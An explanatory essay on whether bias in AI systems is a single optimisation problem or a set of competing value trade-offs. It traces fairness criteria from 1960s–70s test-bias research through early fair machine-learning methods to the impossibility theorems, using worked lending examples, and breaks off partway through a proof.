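# Bias in AI systems: one optimisation problem or competing trade-offs

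## What it would mean to treat bias as one optimisation problem

Bias in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a systematic tendency to favour some people, groups or viewpoints over others. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a survey of the evidence by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, collects documented cases from face recognition, forecasts of reoffending, healthcare and screening of job applications. Newer cases come from chatbots and image generators, which tend to depict pilots as men and hairdressers as women.

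Most of these systems learn by adjusting themselves to get the best possible numerical score, so one natural response to bias is to include a measure of it in that score. The single-objective view is that developers can handle bias by minimising or maximising one well-chosen quantity, whereas the trade-off view is that bias involves several conflicting values, such as fairness, privacy, diversity and realism, and that no formula alone can settle how to balance them.

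### Bias as error and bias as unfairness

Statisticians use the word bias for error that leans one way. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is biased in this sense, while one whose readings scatter evenly around the true weight is only imprecise. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) describes how a lender can make the same kind of error. The lender never observes whether the people it turned away would have repaid. If its records also leave out informal loans, which immigrant communities have historically used more, it will understate how reliably immigrant applicants pay their debts.

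The remedy for this kind of bias is better data or a correction to the model. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a medical risk score that ignored race and underpredicted the risks of Black participants. One likely reason is that underreporting of family history differs by race. A score that included race was better calibrated (its predicted risks were closer to the real ones). It also raised the Black share of people in the top half of predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%.

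The other common sense of bias is unfair treatment. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, separate the two senses by calling a mismatch between a model and the world an "error bias" and a difference in how a system treats groups an "inequality bias". They add a third category, "process biases", for departures from an ideal way of reasoning. They argue that unequal treatment is not always unfair, since a hospital is right to give scarce care to the patients at highest risk. Lindloff and Siegert (2025), in *Defining bias in AI-systems*, make the converse point that equal treatment can be unfair. In their example, a single school curriculum built on data about every child in the world would still be unfair to a child with a disability.

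Reducing prediction error alone can do little to reduce bias, as one hospital algorithm shows. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used commercial product that selects patients for extra help by predicting the cost of their care. By some measures of accuracy, cost looked like a good proxy for health. But Black patients had worse access to care, so less money was spent on them, and at any given risk score they were considerably sicker than White patients. A more accurate forecast of cost would not have reduced this unfairness. The team calculated that remedying the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

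A defender of the single-objective view has a fairly good reply, which is that the algorithm was in fact wrong about illness and a better target corrected it. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the team later built a corrected version that was both fairer and more accurate, though the original findings concern one algorithm at one medical centre. The reply fails when the system already predicts the right quantity well and the unfairness lies in the world. Mitchell and colleagues imagine perfect measurements of crime. The data would contain no statistical bias, but they would still carry what the researchers call societal bias, because crime rates depend partly on how a society defines crime. The lender can face the same difficulty. If past exclusion from good jobs has left one group poorer and less able to repay, even a perfect forecast of repayment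 will lead the lender to refuse that group more often.

### A lender with two groups of applicants

The vocabulary of optimisation is easiest to learn from a made-up example. A lender has 1,000 applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B. The groups differ in a sensitive attribute, a personal trait, such as sex or ethnicity, for which unequal treatment is suspect or unlawful. A model gives every applicant a probability of repaying, and for simplicity these probabilities are correct. In group A, 600 people have a 90% chance of repaying, 200 have a 75% chance and 200 have a 50% chance. In group B, the numbers are 400, 200 and 400. The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome in question (here, repayment), is therefore 79% in group A and 71% in group B. A repaid loan earns the lender £100 and a default costs it £400.

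An objective function is the quantity that a learning procedure is designed to minimise or maximise. The lender's objective is expected profit. A loan to someone who repays with probability *p* earns an average of 100*p* − 400(1 − *p*) pounds, or 500*p* − 400, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. So the lender approves only applicants with a 90% chance of repaying. It makes an average of £50 on each of 1,000 loans, and it approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B.

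A constraint is a condition that a solution must meet, however well it scores on the objective. Suppose a regulator demands equal approval rates, which is called demographic parity and is one of several formal fairness criteria. The cheapest way to comply is to approve 75% of group B's 200 applicants as well. The lender loses an average of £25 per group B applicant, and its total profit falls from £50,000 to £45,000.

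The lender could also leave the gap legal and put a price on it. It would then maximise

profit − λ × gap,

where the gap is the difference in approval rates in percentage points and λ is a penalty weight, a number that says how much one term counts against another. Closing the gap by one point takes ten more loans to group B's 75% applicants, at a cost of £250. With λ below £250 the lender leaves the whole gap in place, and with λ above £250 it closes the gap completely. (With a smoother spread of scores the change would be more gradual.) The repayment data cannot tell the lender whether λ ought to be 200 or 300.

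| Policy | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone at 90% | 600 | 400 | 20 points | £50,000 |
| Also approve half of B's applicants at 75% | 600 | 500 | 10 points | £47,500 |
| Also approve all of B's applicants at 75% | 600 | 600 | 0 points | £45,000 |
| Approve at 90%, but turn away 200 of them in A | 400 | 400 | 0 points | £40,000 |

The policies that earn £50,000, £47,500 and £45,000 lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of options where improving one measure means worsening another. The £40,000 policy does not, because the £45,000 policy has the same zero gap and earns £5,000 more. Anyone who cares only about profit and the gap can therefore reject the £40,000 policy, whatever weight they give to each. Choosing among the policies on the frontier requires a judgement about how much profit to give up for each point of reduction in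 the gap.

Even this small model contains an implicit judgement, because it counts every refusal equally. Mitchell and colleagues point out that being refused a loan for education will probably change a person's life more than being refused a loan for a holiday home.

### Three readings of the single-objective view

The claim that bias is one optimisation problem can mean at least three things, and someone can accept one of them while rejecting another.

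Treating bias as one optimisation problem would mean that a single measure captures it and that a lower score is always better. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), a method for modelling and reducing bias, comes close to this. It aims for the predictor with the least error on unbiased data, even though only biased data are available. Simply minimising error on the biased data would reproduce their unfair patterns, so somebody has to decide what the records would have looked like without the bias. There may be no general method for doing this. Bengio notes that it remains unclear how to distinguish data that reflect legitimate differences between groups, such as disease rates, from data that perpetuate bias. A simpler metric can also fail badly, since a lender that minimises only the gap in approval rates between groups can reduce it to zero by refusing everybody.

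On the one-formula reading, several measures matter and a single formula can combine them, as "profit − λ × gap" does. This is called scalarisation, which means turning several measures into one number to rank the options. Its simplest form is a weighted sum. Mitchell and colleagues list something similar among the assumptions that designers of prediction-based systems make, often without stating them. The assumption is that progress towards the overall goal fits a scalar utility function, a single number that depends only on decisions and outcomes. They also note that the goals behind a system are often in real conflict, which more data will not resolve. A single formula can still combine conflicting goals, provided that there is some rate at which one can be exchanged for another.

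On the no-judgement reading, nobody has anything left to judge once the formula is fixed. This is trivially true of the ranking, because arithmetic will rank the options under any formula. The claim worth disputing is that the top-ranked option is fair because it ranks first, so nobody needs to review the results. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) takes the opposite position, that a biased outcome may reflect a real difference in the world and someone must judge whether it amounts to unfair discrimination. For Waters and Honenberger, much of the judgement comes earlier, when developers choose which measures of fairness apply to a case and which to prioritise if the measures are incompatible. A lender could easily accept the one-formula reading without this one, by treating λ as provisional and revising it after looking at who was being refused.

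### The argument for compromise

The trade-off view rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The values at stake are distinct.
2. They conflict in real systems.
3. No formula settles the conflict without a further value judgement.
4. So people need a compromise framework, a procedure for choosing and justifying a balance between the values.

All three premises hold for the imaginary lender. Profit and equal approval are different goals, each point of equality costs £250, and someone has to set λ. But the lender could pick a value for λ and tell no one, so the conclusion follows only if someone owes a justification for that choice, presumably to the applicants.

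A defender of the one-metric reading has to deny (1), by arguing that the apparently separate values come down to one underlying quantity, or deny (2), by arguing that they are separate but rise and fall together, so a single metric can stand in for the rest. Correcting the hospital algorithm improved both its fairness and its accuracy, so (2) cannot be true of every system and every pair of values. But the trade-off view only requires (2) to be true often enough, in cases that matter.

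Defenders of the one-formula reading can accept both (1) and (2). They deny (3) if they expect to take the weights from the law, market prices or a survey without any further judgement about whether those are the right sources. If they accept that someone chose λ on moral grounds, they do not disagree with the argument, and their formula is a way of writing the compromise down.

The strong form of the no-judgement reading is that the formula never needed a value judgement, which contradicts (3). Defenders of a milder form accept that choosing the formula took a value judgement but reject (4), at least as an ongoing requirement, because they think people can settle the balance once and then leave the optimiser to run unattended.

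Experiments and proofs can show whether premise (2) holds for a given pair of values, but premise (3) is a philosophical claim. If we found that the values rarely conflict, premise (3) would matter less, but it would not be false for that reason.

### The International AI Safety Report

The disagreement over (2) appears within a single paragraph of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio writes that many desirable properties of general-purpose AI involve trade-offs, such as a "four-way trade-off between fairness, accuracy, privacy, and efficiency". He says policymakers must weigh such priorities against each other, especially when they regulate high-stakes uses. He also mentions mathematical findings that no system may be able to satisfy every fairness criterion at once.

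Bengio also cites research that questions these trade-offs. Some researchers argue that a system can meet several fairness criteria together to a significant extent. Empirical results also suggest that developers can often reduce bias without complex methods or a significant loss of accuracy. As Bengio presents it, this research addresses fairness and accuracy but not privacy or efficiency. Even if the loss of accuracy is often negligible, it may still be significant in particular systems.

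The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), has no separate section on bias. It narrows its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and a footnote names bias and privacy among the issues that the 2025 edition covered and this one leaves out. The narrower scope gives no reason to think that the writers had changed their minds about the trade-off. The glossary does define "pluralistic alignment", an approach to building AI that tries to represent and balance the preferences of different groups, which sometimes conflict.

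Other surveys in 2026 have left the question open. The responsible AI chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026*, a survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), concludes that improving one dimension tends to worsen another. In one of the supporting studies, Kemmerzell and Schreiner trained image classifiers on four sets of facial images and tried to improve fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness (steady performance under disturbance) one at a time. No intervention improved all four, but the conflicts varied considerably in size. Training on more varied images, which was meant to increase robustness, also improved explainability and accuracy, and reduced privacy and fairness only slightly. Stanford HAI cautions that the studies it cites deal with specific tasks rather than general-purpose systems, and that the field has no shared framework for measuring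 or comparing the trade-offs.

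## How early work on fair algorithms framed the problem

Education researchers and psychologists debated formal definitions of fairness about forty years before computer scientists took up the subject. They worked on tests for college entry and employment, which closely resemble prediction models. A test turns a person's answers into a score, usually by adding them up, and a college or employer uses the score to predict how well the person will do. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace this research to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which outlawed racial discrimination by larger employers and by universities that received federal money. Critics soon asked whether the tests violated the new law.

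### Cleary and Thorndike

*Test Bias* (Cleary, 1966) gave the first quantitative definition of bias, under which a test is biased for members of a group if predictions based on it are consistently too high or too low for them. The check uses a regression line, the straight line that best predicts an outcome, such as college grades, from a test score. For example, if a line fitted to all students predicts an average grade of 2.5 for those who score 500, but Black students with that score average 2.8, the test underpredicts Black students' grades. A college that relies on the common line will then reject some of them in favour of people who will do worse. If every group falls on the same line, the test is unbiased in Cleary's sense, however far apart the groups' average scores are.

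Cleary compared scores on the SAT, the US college entrance test, with grades at three racially integrated colleges. She identified students' race from admissions office data, a civil rights organisation's list of Black students and class photographs. She found little evidence that the SAT was a biased predictor of grades. Larger studies later found that it overpredicted the grades of Black students, though Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that the grades may have been more biased than the test.

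Cleary's definition treats bias as a kind of prediction error, so it is the closest in the testing debate to the single-objective view. But it can detect bias only relative to an outcome that everyone accepts as sound, a weakness that the hospital algorithm later exposed. The psychologist Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that earlier discussions had assumed a "perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased" measure of success.

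Thorndike thought that a test's fairness depends on how an institution uses it, and that comparing groups' average scores is not enough to judge it. He proposed that an institution should select from each group in proportion to the share of that group who would succeed. If 50% of group A and 80% of group B could pass a course, a college with few places might admit 10% of A and 16% of B. It could do this by setting a different pass mark for each group.

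These two criteria can lead to very different decisions when a test is imprecise and one group does worse on average. Cole's *Bias in Selection* gives an example with 100 minority applicants, 400 majority applicants and 100 places. Both groups fall on the same regression line, so the test is unbiased by Cleary's definition. About 31% of the minority group and 50% of the majority group would succeed if admitted. Choosing the applicants with the highest predicted outcomes admits 4.5% of the minority group and 23.9% of the majority group. Thorndike's criterion admits 13.3% of the minority group and 21.6% of the majority group.

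Cole preferred another rule, the equal opportunity model, which gives applicants who would succeed the same chance of selection whatever their group. It admits 16.4% of the minority group in this case. In current terms, it requires equal true-positive rates; equalised odds also requires equal false-positive rates. Cole argued that applicants able to succeed have a claim on the institution, and that the institution should bear the consequences when a test predicts badly for some of them. In another hypothetical case, selecting by predicted outcome would admit nobody from the minority group, although 15.9% of its members could succeed.

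The loss to the institution was fairly small in Cole's examples. At most, moving from a rule designed around the employer's risk to the equal opportunity model lowered the success rate among those selected from 88% to 81%, or from 81% to 75%. These figures come from invented distributions, so they may not be typical.

### Darlington's four correlations

Cleary had defined fairness through regression lines and Thorndike through selection rates, which made their criteria hard to compare. In 1971, Richard Darlington restated them as correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. Here A is group membership, R is the test score, Y is the outcome, and ρ(A,Y) is the correlation between group and outcome. Darlington asked how strongly group and score could correlate on a fair test.

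In the table, group and outcome correlate at 0.2. The table gives the "fair" correlation between group and score for tests that correlate with the outcome at 0.5, 0.8 and 1 (a perfect test).

| Criterion | Fair value of ρ(A,R) | Test at 0.5 | Test at 0.8 | Test at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary: among people with equal scores, group does not help to predict the outcome | ρ(A,Y) ÷ ρ(R,Y) | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
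| Thorndike: the score is as closely related to group as the outcome is | ρ(A,Y) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Among people with equal outcomes, group does not help to predict the score | ρ(A,Y) × ρ(R,Y) | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| The score is unrelated to group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If test scores correlate with the outcome at 0.5, Cleary's criterion gives 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. When a test is weak, only a large difference in scores can account for the whole difference in outcomes. In the third row, group affects the score only through the outcome, and a weak test picks up only part of that effect, so the result is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The last row is close to what computer scientists now call demographic parity. A test whose scores correlate with group at 0.2 would therefore be fair by Thorndike's criterion and unfair by the other three.

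The first three criteria agree if the test is perfect, and all four agree if group and outcome are uncorrelated. Otherwise they conflict. As the test gets worse, Cleary's criterion allows a larger group difference and the third criterion allows a smaller one. If the test correlates with the outcome at less than 0.2, Cleary's criterion would require a correlation above 1, so no such test could meet it. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that the correlation versions match the original criteria only under restrictive assumptions, such as jointly bell-shaped distributions. Even so, Darlington proved that fairness criteria can be incompatible about 45 years before the better-known impossibility theorems for algorithms.

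Thorndike's value is the geometric mean of the values above and below it in the table (0.2 is the square root of 0.4 × 0.1). Darlington therefore called it a compromise and warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

### Cultural optimality and expected utility

Darlington did not adopt any of the four. He proposed to replace the idea of a culturally fair test with "cultural optimality", which requires a policy decision about how to balance accuracy against cultural factors. Cole explains the procedure. The institution first decides how large a difference in outcome it would accept in order to select a member of the minority group, and calls this number *k*. It then selects people on

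Y − *k*C,

where Y is the predicted outcome and C is 0 for minority applicants and 1 for majority applicants. If *k* is 0.3 grade points, a majority applicant with a predicted grade of 3.0 ranks level with a minority applicant at 2.7. If *k* is zero, the procedure reduces to choosing the highest predicted outcomes. In Cole's case with 100 places, a *k* of 0.5 raises the share of the minority group admitted from 4.5% to 20%.

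This is scalarisation, and *k*, like the lender's λ, is a weight that cannot be derived from the data. Darlington treated *k* as a subjective value and suggested a technique for eliciting it from the people responsible. Cole objected that the procedure builds in favouritism from the start and that people using it may overlook whether those selected will succeed.

In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to fair selection. Its lead article, by Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick, set out several more criteria, including the one now called equalised odds. Petersen and Novick argued that group parity criteria could end up legitimising the discrimination they were meant to correct. They wanted institutions to maximise expected utility instead, by scoring how good or bad each possible result would be, weighting each score by its probability, and choosing the policy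 with the highest total. Institutions could include in these scores a high social value for "equalizing opportunity and reducing disadvantage".

Petersen (1976), in *An Expected Utility Model for “Optimal” Selection*, developed the mathematics for threshold utilities, which depend only on whether a person passes or fails. Suppose, for example, that a college assigns a utility of 1 to admitting someone who succeeds, −1 to admitting someone who fails and 0 to rejecting someone. If it has places to spare, it should admit anyone with more than a 50% chance of success. If it assigns 1.5 to the success of an applicant from a disadvantaged group, the threshold for that group falls to 40%, where the expected gain (1.5 × 0.4) equals the expected loss (1 × 0.6).

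Others writing at the time openly acknowledged the value judgements involved. Robert Linn had introduced what is now called predictive parity in 1973, without recommending it. In 1976 he wrote that "Values are implicit in the models" and that people needed to deal with them explicitly. John Hunter and Frank Schmidt linked the rival criteria to ethical positions such as individualism and proportional representation. By the mid-1970s, the debate contained most of the argument for compromise: several criteria, a proof that some of them conflict, and a recognition that statistical methods could not determine which to use.

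### Why the testing research faded

Hutchinson and Mitchell report that research on quantitative definitions of test fairness seems to have stopped after the 1976 issue. In 2001, Cole and Michael Zieky called the results disappointing. Researchers had found no generally agreed way to tell whether a test was fair, and the profession's view of fairness often conflicted with the public's. Hutchinson and Mitchell blame the attempt to identify fairness unambiguously, which drew researchers away from the practical needs of politics and the law.

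Work on fair selection had not completely halted by 1981, when Mellenbergh and van der Linden's *The linear utility model for optimal selection* derived pass marks for different groups that would maximise expected utility.

Many researchers moved to a narrower problem, bias in single test questions. Under a 1979 definition, a question is unbiased if people of equal ability are equally likely to answer it correctly, whatever their group. In practice, researchers often use the score on the whole test to measure ability. This simplified the analysis, since the test's producer controls the score and does not need data on later success. It also left aside whom to admit.

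Public authorities still had to settle that question. In 1981 the US Employment Service began, without public debate, to rank test-takers against others of their own ethnic group, a practice known as race-norming. It was highly controversial by the mid-1980s, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The formula put a particular balance into effect but did not give people who disliked that balance a reason to accept it.

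### Discrimination as a measurable quantity

Computer scientists took up the problem in the late 2000s, mostly without reference to the testing literature. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, studied classifiers, programs that sort people into categories such as "hire" and "reject". Their example was an employment bureau whose records favour White men for senior posts. A classifier trained on those records will learn the same preference.

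They measured discrimination as a difference in rates:

discrimination = share of the favoured group given the good outcome − share of the deprived group given it.

In their example of ten job applicants, the employer accepted four of the five men and two of the five women, so discrimination is 4/5 − 2/5, or 40 percentage points. A value of zero corresponds to demographic parity. They acknowledged arguments for other measures, such as a ratio, and chose the difference partly because it is easy to understand.

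Leaving the sensitive attribute out of the data may do very little to reduce discrimination. On a US census dataset used to predict who earned more than $50,000, a decision tree (a classifier that works through a series of yes-or-no questions) had 16.48 points of discrimination between men and women. Without the column for sex, it had 16.65 points, because other columns, such as occupation, can stand in for sex. On Dutch census data, removing the column did reduce discrimination, but only from 34.91 points to 17.92.

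Kamiran and Calders therefore changed the training data. In the method they called massaging, a model ranks the applicants by their estimated chance of acceptance. The researchers then relabel the rejected women with the highest chances as accepted, and an equal number of accepted men with the lowest chances as rejected. Among the ten applicants, relabelling one woman with a 40% chance and one man with a 69% chance is enough to leave three accepted women and three accepted men. A gentler method, reweighing, keeps the labels but gives some records more weight. If sex and acceptance were unrelated, accepted women would make up 50% × 60% = 30% of the applicants. They make up 20%, so each accepted woman gets a weight of 30/20 = 1.5.

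They stated plainly that the task is "a multi-objective optimization problem", and the classifiers they defined as best are those on the Pareto frontier between accuracy and discrimination. They also proved how steep it is. Start with a perfect classifier, one that reproduces every recorded decision, and keep the number of acceptances fixed. Then the smallest possible loss is

accuracy lost = 2 × (share of women) × (share of men) × discrimination removed.

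For the ten applicants this comes to 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 40 = 20 points, or the two decisions that the swap changes. Real classifiers that output a probability for each person can do better than this straight line at first, because changing the most doubtful decisions reduces accuracy only slightly. On the census data, one of their methods reduced the decision tree's discrimination from 16.48 points to 3.32, while accuracy fell only from 86.05% to 84.3%.

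Accuracy in these results means agreement with the original labels. If those labels reflect past discrimination, part of the accuracy the classifier loses is agreement with that discrimination, which is hardly a loss. Kamiran and Calders acknowledged that insisting on accuracy was debatable in such cases, but argued that any alternative would require assumptions about which people had unfair labels, and that those assumptions would favour some methods in the comparison.

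They also assumed that the user wants the most accurate classifier with no discrimination at all, which selects one point on the frontier. But they did not think zero was always the right target. In their discussion of future work, they considered it acceptable for a car insurer to refuse more men than women because more men have had several accidents.

### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, thought demographic parity was too weak to define fairness. A firm could interview minority applicants at the same rate as everyone else but deliberately choose unqualified ones, then use their failure to justify future discrimination. This would satisfy parity but be very unfair to the best minority candidates.

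Their alternative was that any two people who are similar with respect to a task should receive similar treatment. They wrote this as a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently because its objective and constraints are all linear:

minimise the average of L(x, a) over people x and outcomes a,

subject to D(μx, μy) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y.

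Here μx gives the probability that person x receives each outcome, since decisions may be partly random. L(x, a) is the loss to the decision-maker, such as a bank, when person x receives outcome a. The function d measures how different two people are for the task, from near 0 if they are almost alike to near 1 if they are very different. D is the difference between their outcome probabilities.

Suppose a lender expects to gain £100 from lending to one applicant and lose £40 from lending to another, and the distance between them is 0.1. The lender would otherwise lend only to the first, but the constraint means their chances of a loan can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Its best option is to approve the first applicant with certainty and the second with a probability of 90%, for an expected profit of £100 − £36 = £64.

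This programme has no penalty weight, because extra profit cannot justify violating a constraint. The value judgement is in d, the measure of who counts as similar. Dwork and colleagues expected that a regulator would typically impose d or a civil rights organisation would propose it. They wanted it to be public and open to continual revision, and admitted that justifying access to such a measure was among the most challenging parts of the framework.

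The trade-off between values returns when two groups differ greatly. Suppose nearly all members of a minority have low credit scores, and the similarity measure rates low and high scorers as very different. The similarity constraint then permits very different average treatment of the two groups. If a regulator also demands demographic parity, the lender may have to treat everybody the same, whatever their credit, to satisfy both requirements. Dwork and colleagues suggested keeping parity, applying the similarity constraint within each group, and relaxing it between groups. The programme must then minimise both the lender's loss and the departure from similar treatment across groups, which they called a "bicriteria optimization problem".

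### Three terms with three weights

Three members of that team later co-wrote *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013), which describes a method meant to learn its own measure of similarity and handle people who were not in the original data. The method replaces each person's record with a new description that keeps as much information as possible but hides which group the person belongs to. An impartial party would produce the descriptions, and companies would then use them for whatever predictions they needed.

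The method summarises people by their closeness to a small set of prototypes, which are typical records that the system learns. Someone might be 70% prototype 1 and 30% prototype 2. Learning consists of choosing the prototypes, and the prediction attached to each, so as to minimise

L = Az·Lz + Ax·Lx + Ay·Ly.

Lz measures unfairness. For each prototype, the system calculates how strongly members of the protected group belong to it on average, does the same for everyone else, and takes the absolute difference. Lz is the sum of these differences. If it is zero, the prototypes on average carry no information about group membership, and the two groups receive favourable predictions at the same rate. Lx measures lost information. The system tries to rebuild each original record from the prototypes and adds up the squared errors. Ly measures errors in predicting the outcome and penalises confident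 mistakes more heavily. The multipliers Az, Ax and Ay are penalty weights.

Zemel and colleagues chose the weights by searching 30 combinations. They fixed Ax at 0.01 and tried 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 for each of the others, as well as 0 for Az. They reported results for two selection criteria. One was the lowest discrimination on a separate set of data, and the other was the largest value of accuracy minus discrimination, which counts a point of accuracy as equal to a point of discrimination. They gave no argument for weighting the two equally, and the search could not justify it, because choosing among the combinations already required a criterion.

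They tested the method on German credit records, US income data and the hospital stays of 147,473 patients. It reduced discrimination to very low levels while keeping accuracy fairly high. Overall it did better than an earlier relabelling method by Kamiran and Calders and a penalty method by Toshihiro Kamishima and colleagues. It also treated similar people more consistently on all three datasets. They then reused the descriptions learned for predicting income to predict age. Accuracy fell by less than 7% compared with a model trained on the raw data, while discrimination between men and women fell by more than 97%.

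### Penalties and limits

Kamishima's 2011 method has a simpler objective. As Zemel and colleagues describe it, the method fits a logistic regression (a standard model for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome) and adds a penalty for prejudice based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A single weight sets the strength of the penalty. For their comparison, Zemel's team tried weights from 0 to 3 and kept the one that scored best on their own selection criteria.

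Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, used a limit in place of a penalty. A classifier of the type they studied draws a boundary between the people it accepts and the people it rejects. Their method finds the most accurate boundary for which

−c ≤ covariance between the sensitive attribute and distance from the boundary ≤ c.

Covariance, like correlation, measures how much two quantities vary together. Setting c to zero rules out any linear relationship between a person's sex and how far they fall on the accepted side. A larger c allows a stronger relationship and usually a more accurate classifier. In many standard problems, each value of c corresponds to some penalty weight, so a limit and a penalty lead to the same model.

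Zafar and colleagues took their standard from US discrimination law, which has a rule of thumb that a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. If an employer accepts 50% of men, it should accept at least 40% of women. They noted that some users might prefer a minimum ratio of 50%, and left the choice to the "system administrator".

They tried the method on income data for 45,222 people, in which 31.25% of men and 11.36% of women earned more than $50,000. As they lowered c, the gap between the predicted shares of high earners among men and women narrowed, and accuracy fell. At any level of fairness, their classifiers were more accurate than two cruder ways of adjusting the predictions.

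Without further adjustment, the optimiser in the experiment always met the fairness constraint by moving more people into the low-income category, because high earners were a minority in the data and this lost the least accuracy. If the favourable category had been a loan, the optimiser would have achieved equality partly by refusing more people. Zafar and colleagues thought this might be undesirable, so they made errors on high earners count double. This added a weight for a value that the original objective had left out.

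### Whether early researchers saw only one objective

The computer scientists who did this early work saw more than one objective. The common claim that early work saw only one fits Cleary's definition of bias reasonably well, but it is wrong about them. Kamiran and Calders drew a frontier between accuracy and discrimination, Zemel's team wrote of "two competing goals" in their abstract, and Zafar's team offered their limit as a way to trade fairness against accuracy. Of the three readings of the single-objective view, these researchers mostly accepted the one-formula reading, but they did not think that a single measure captured everything that mattered.

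The computer scientists named the conflict between values but said little about how to resolve it. Kamiran and Calders recommended one type of classifier to users who put low discrimination first and another to those who put accuracy first. Zafar's team left the decision to an administrator, and Zemel's team left it to a search. A search can find the weights that produce a given mix of accuracy and fairness, but somebody has to decide which mix is acceptable, and people can easily accept a default setting without noticing that they have made that choice. Dwork's team were the exception, since they said who might set the measure their method depended on and wanted the public to be able to dispute it.

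These methods also considered a narrow range of values. Most measured fairness by the gap between groups in favourable decisions and weighed it against accuracy. Researchers studying fairness in testing had compared a wider range of criteria and had written more openly about the values behind them. Hutchinson and Mitchell urged machine-learning researchers to do the same.

Recent work still poses the problem both as one objective, in ProbLog4Fairness, and as several, in Kemmerzell and Schreiner's experiments on four separate properties.

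## When definitions of fairness contradict each other

Most early fair algorithms were designed to equalise the rate of favourable decisions between groups. Other criteria compare decisions with what people later do, and when base rates differ between groups, the main criteria cannot all hold at once. Darlington proved this in 1971 for several definitions of a fair test. The conflict became much better known after 2016, when a news organisation and a software company judged the same risk scores by different criteria and reached opposite conclusions about their fairness.

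### Four criteria

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, and 600 in group A and 400 in group B would repay a loan. Four common fairness criteria each require certain ratios to be the same in both groups.

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approval rate: approved applicants ÷ all applicants |
| Predictive parity | Predictive value: approved applicants who repay ÷ all approved applicants |
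| Equalised odds | True-positive rate: approved applicants who repay ÷ all who would repay; and false-positive rate: approved applicants who default ÷ all who would default |
| Calibration | At every score: applicants with that score who would repay ÷ all applicants with that score |

Calibration applies to scores, while the other three definitions apply to yes-or-no decisions. A stricter version also requires each score to equal the probability of repayment, so that 70% of applicants with a score of 0.7 repay.

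Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that a calibrated score can violate predictive parity once someone turns it into decisions, although the two criteria look alike. The lender in the earlier example had calibrated scores because it correctly estimated each applicant's chance of repaying. If it had approved everyone with a chance of 75% or more, 86.25% of the approved applicants in group A would have repaid, but only 85% in group B, because applicants with a 75% chance made up a larger share of B's approvals.

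### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova used an equation that links the base rate (p), the true-positive rate (TPR), the predictive value (PPV) and the false-positive rate (FPR). Deriving it only takes counting. In a group of N applicants, pN would repay, and the lender approves pN × TPR of them. If the predictive value is 80%, one approved applicant defaults for every four who repay. In general, (1 − PPV)/PPV approved applicants default for each one who repays, so the lender approves pN × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV people who default. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who would default gives

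FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same true-positive rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. (The exception is a lender that never approves anyone who defaults, because both false-positive rates are then zero.)

Suppose the lender's predictive value and true-positive rate are both 80% in each group. In group A it approves 480 of the 600 people who would repay. Those 480 are 80% of its approvals, and the other 20% are 120 of the 400 people who would default, a false-positive rate of 30%. In group B it approves 320 of the 400 who would repay and, by the same calculation, 80 of the 600 who would default, a false-positive rate of 13.3%. An applicant who would default is more than twice as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B.

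The lender could instead equalise the odds, for example by keeping the true-positive rate at 80% and setting the false-positive rate at 20% in both groups. It would then approve 560 people in A and 440 in B, with predictive values of 85.7% and 72.7%. Approval would therefore be a less reliable sign of repayment in group B, which would give anyone relying on it a reason to treat the two groups differently.

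Neither policy satisfies demographic parity. A group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. Under equalised odds, two groups with different base rates can therefore have the same approval rate only if TPR equals FPR. The lender would then approve people who will default at the same rate as people who will repay.

### The theorem for risk scores

A lender that gives each applicant a probability rather than a yes or a no faces a similar limit. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions:

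1. The scores are calibrated within each group, in the strict sense.
2. People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
3. People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

Conditions 2 and 3 adapt equalised odds to scores. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, meaning that the data show for certain who will have the outcome.

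Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a short proof that needs only averages. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal its base rate, which is 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B. Let x be the average score of people who would repay and y the average score of people who would default. Conditions 2 and 3 make x and y the same in both groups, so

0.6 = 0.6x + 0.4y

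0.4 = 0.4x + 0.6y.

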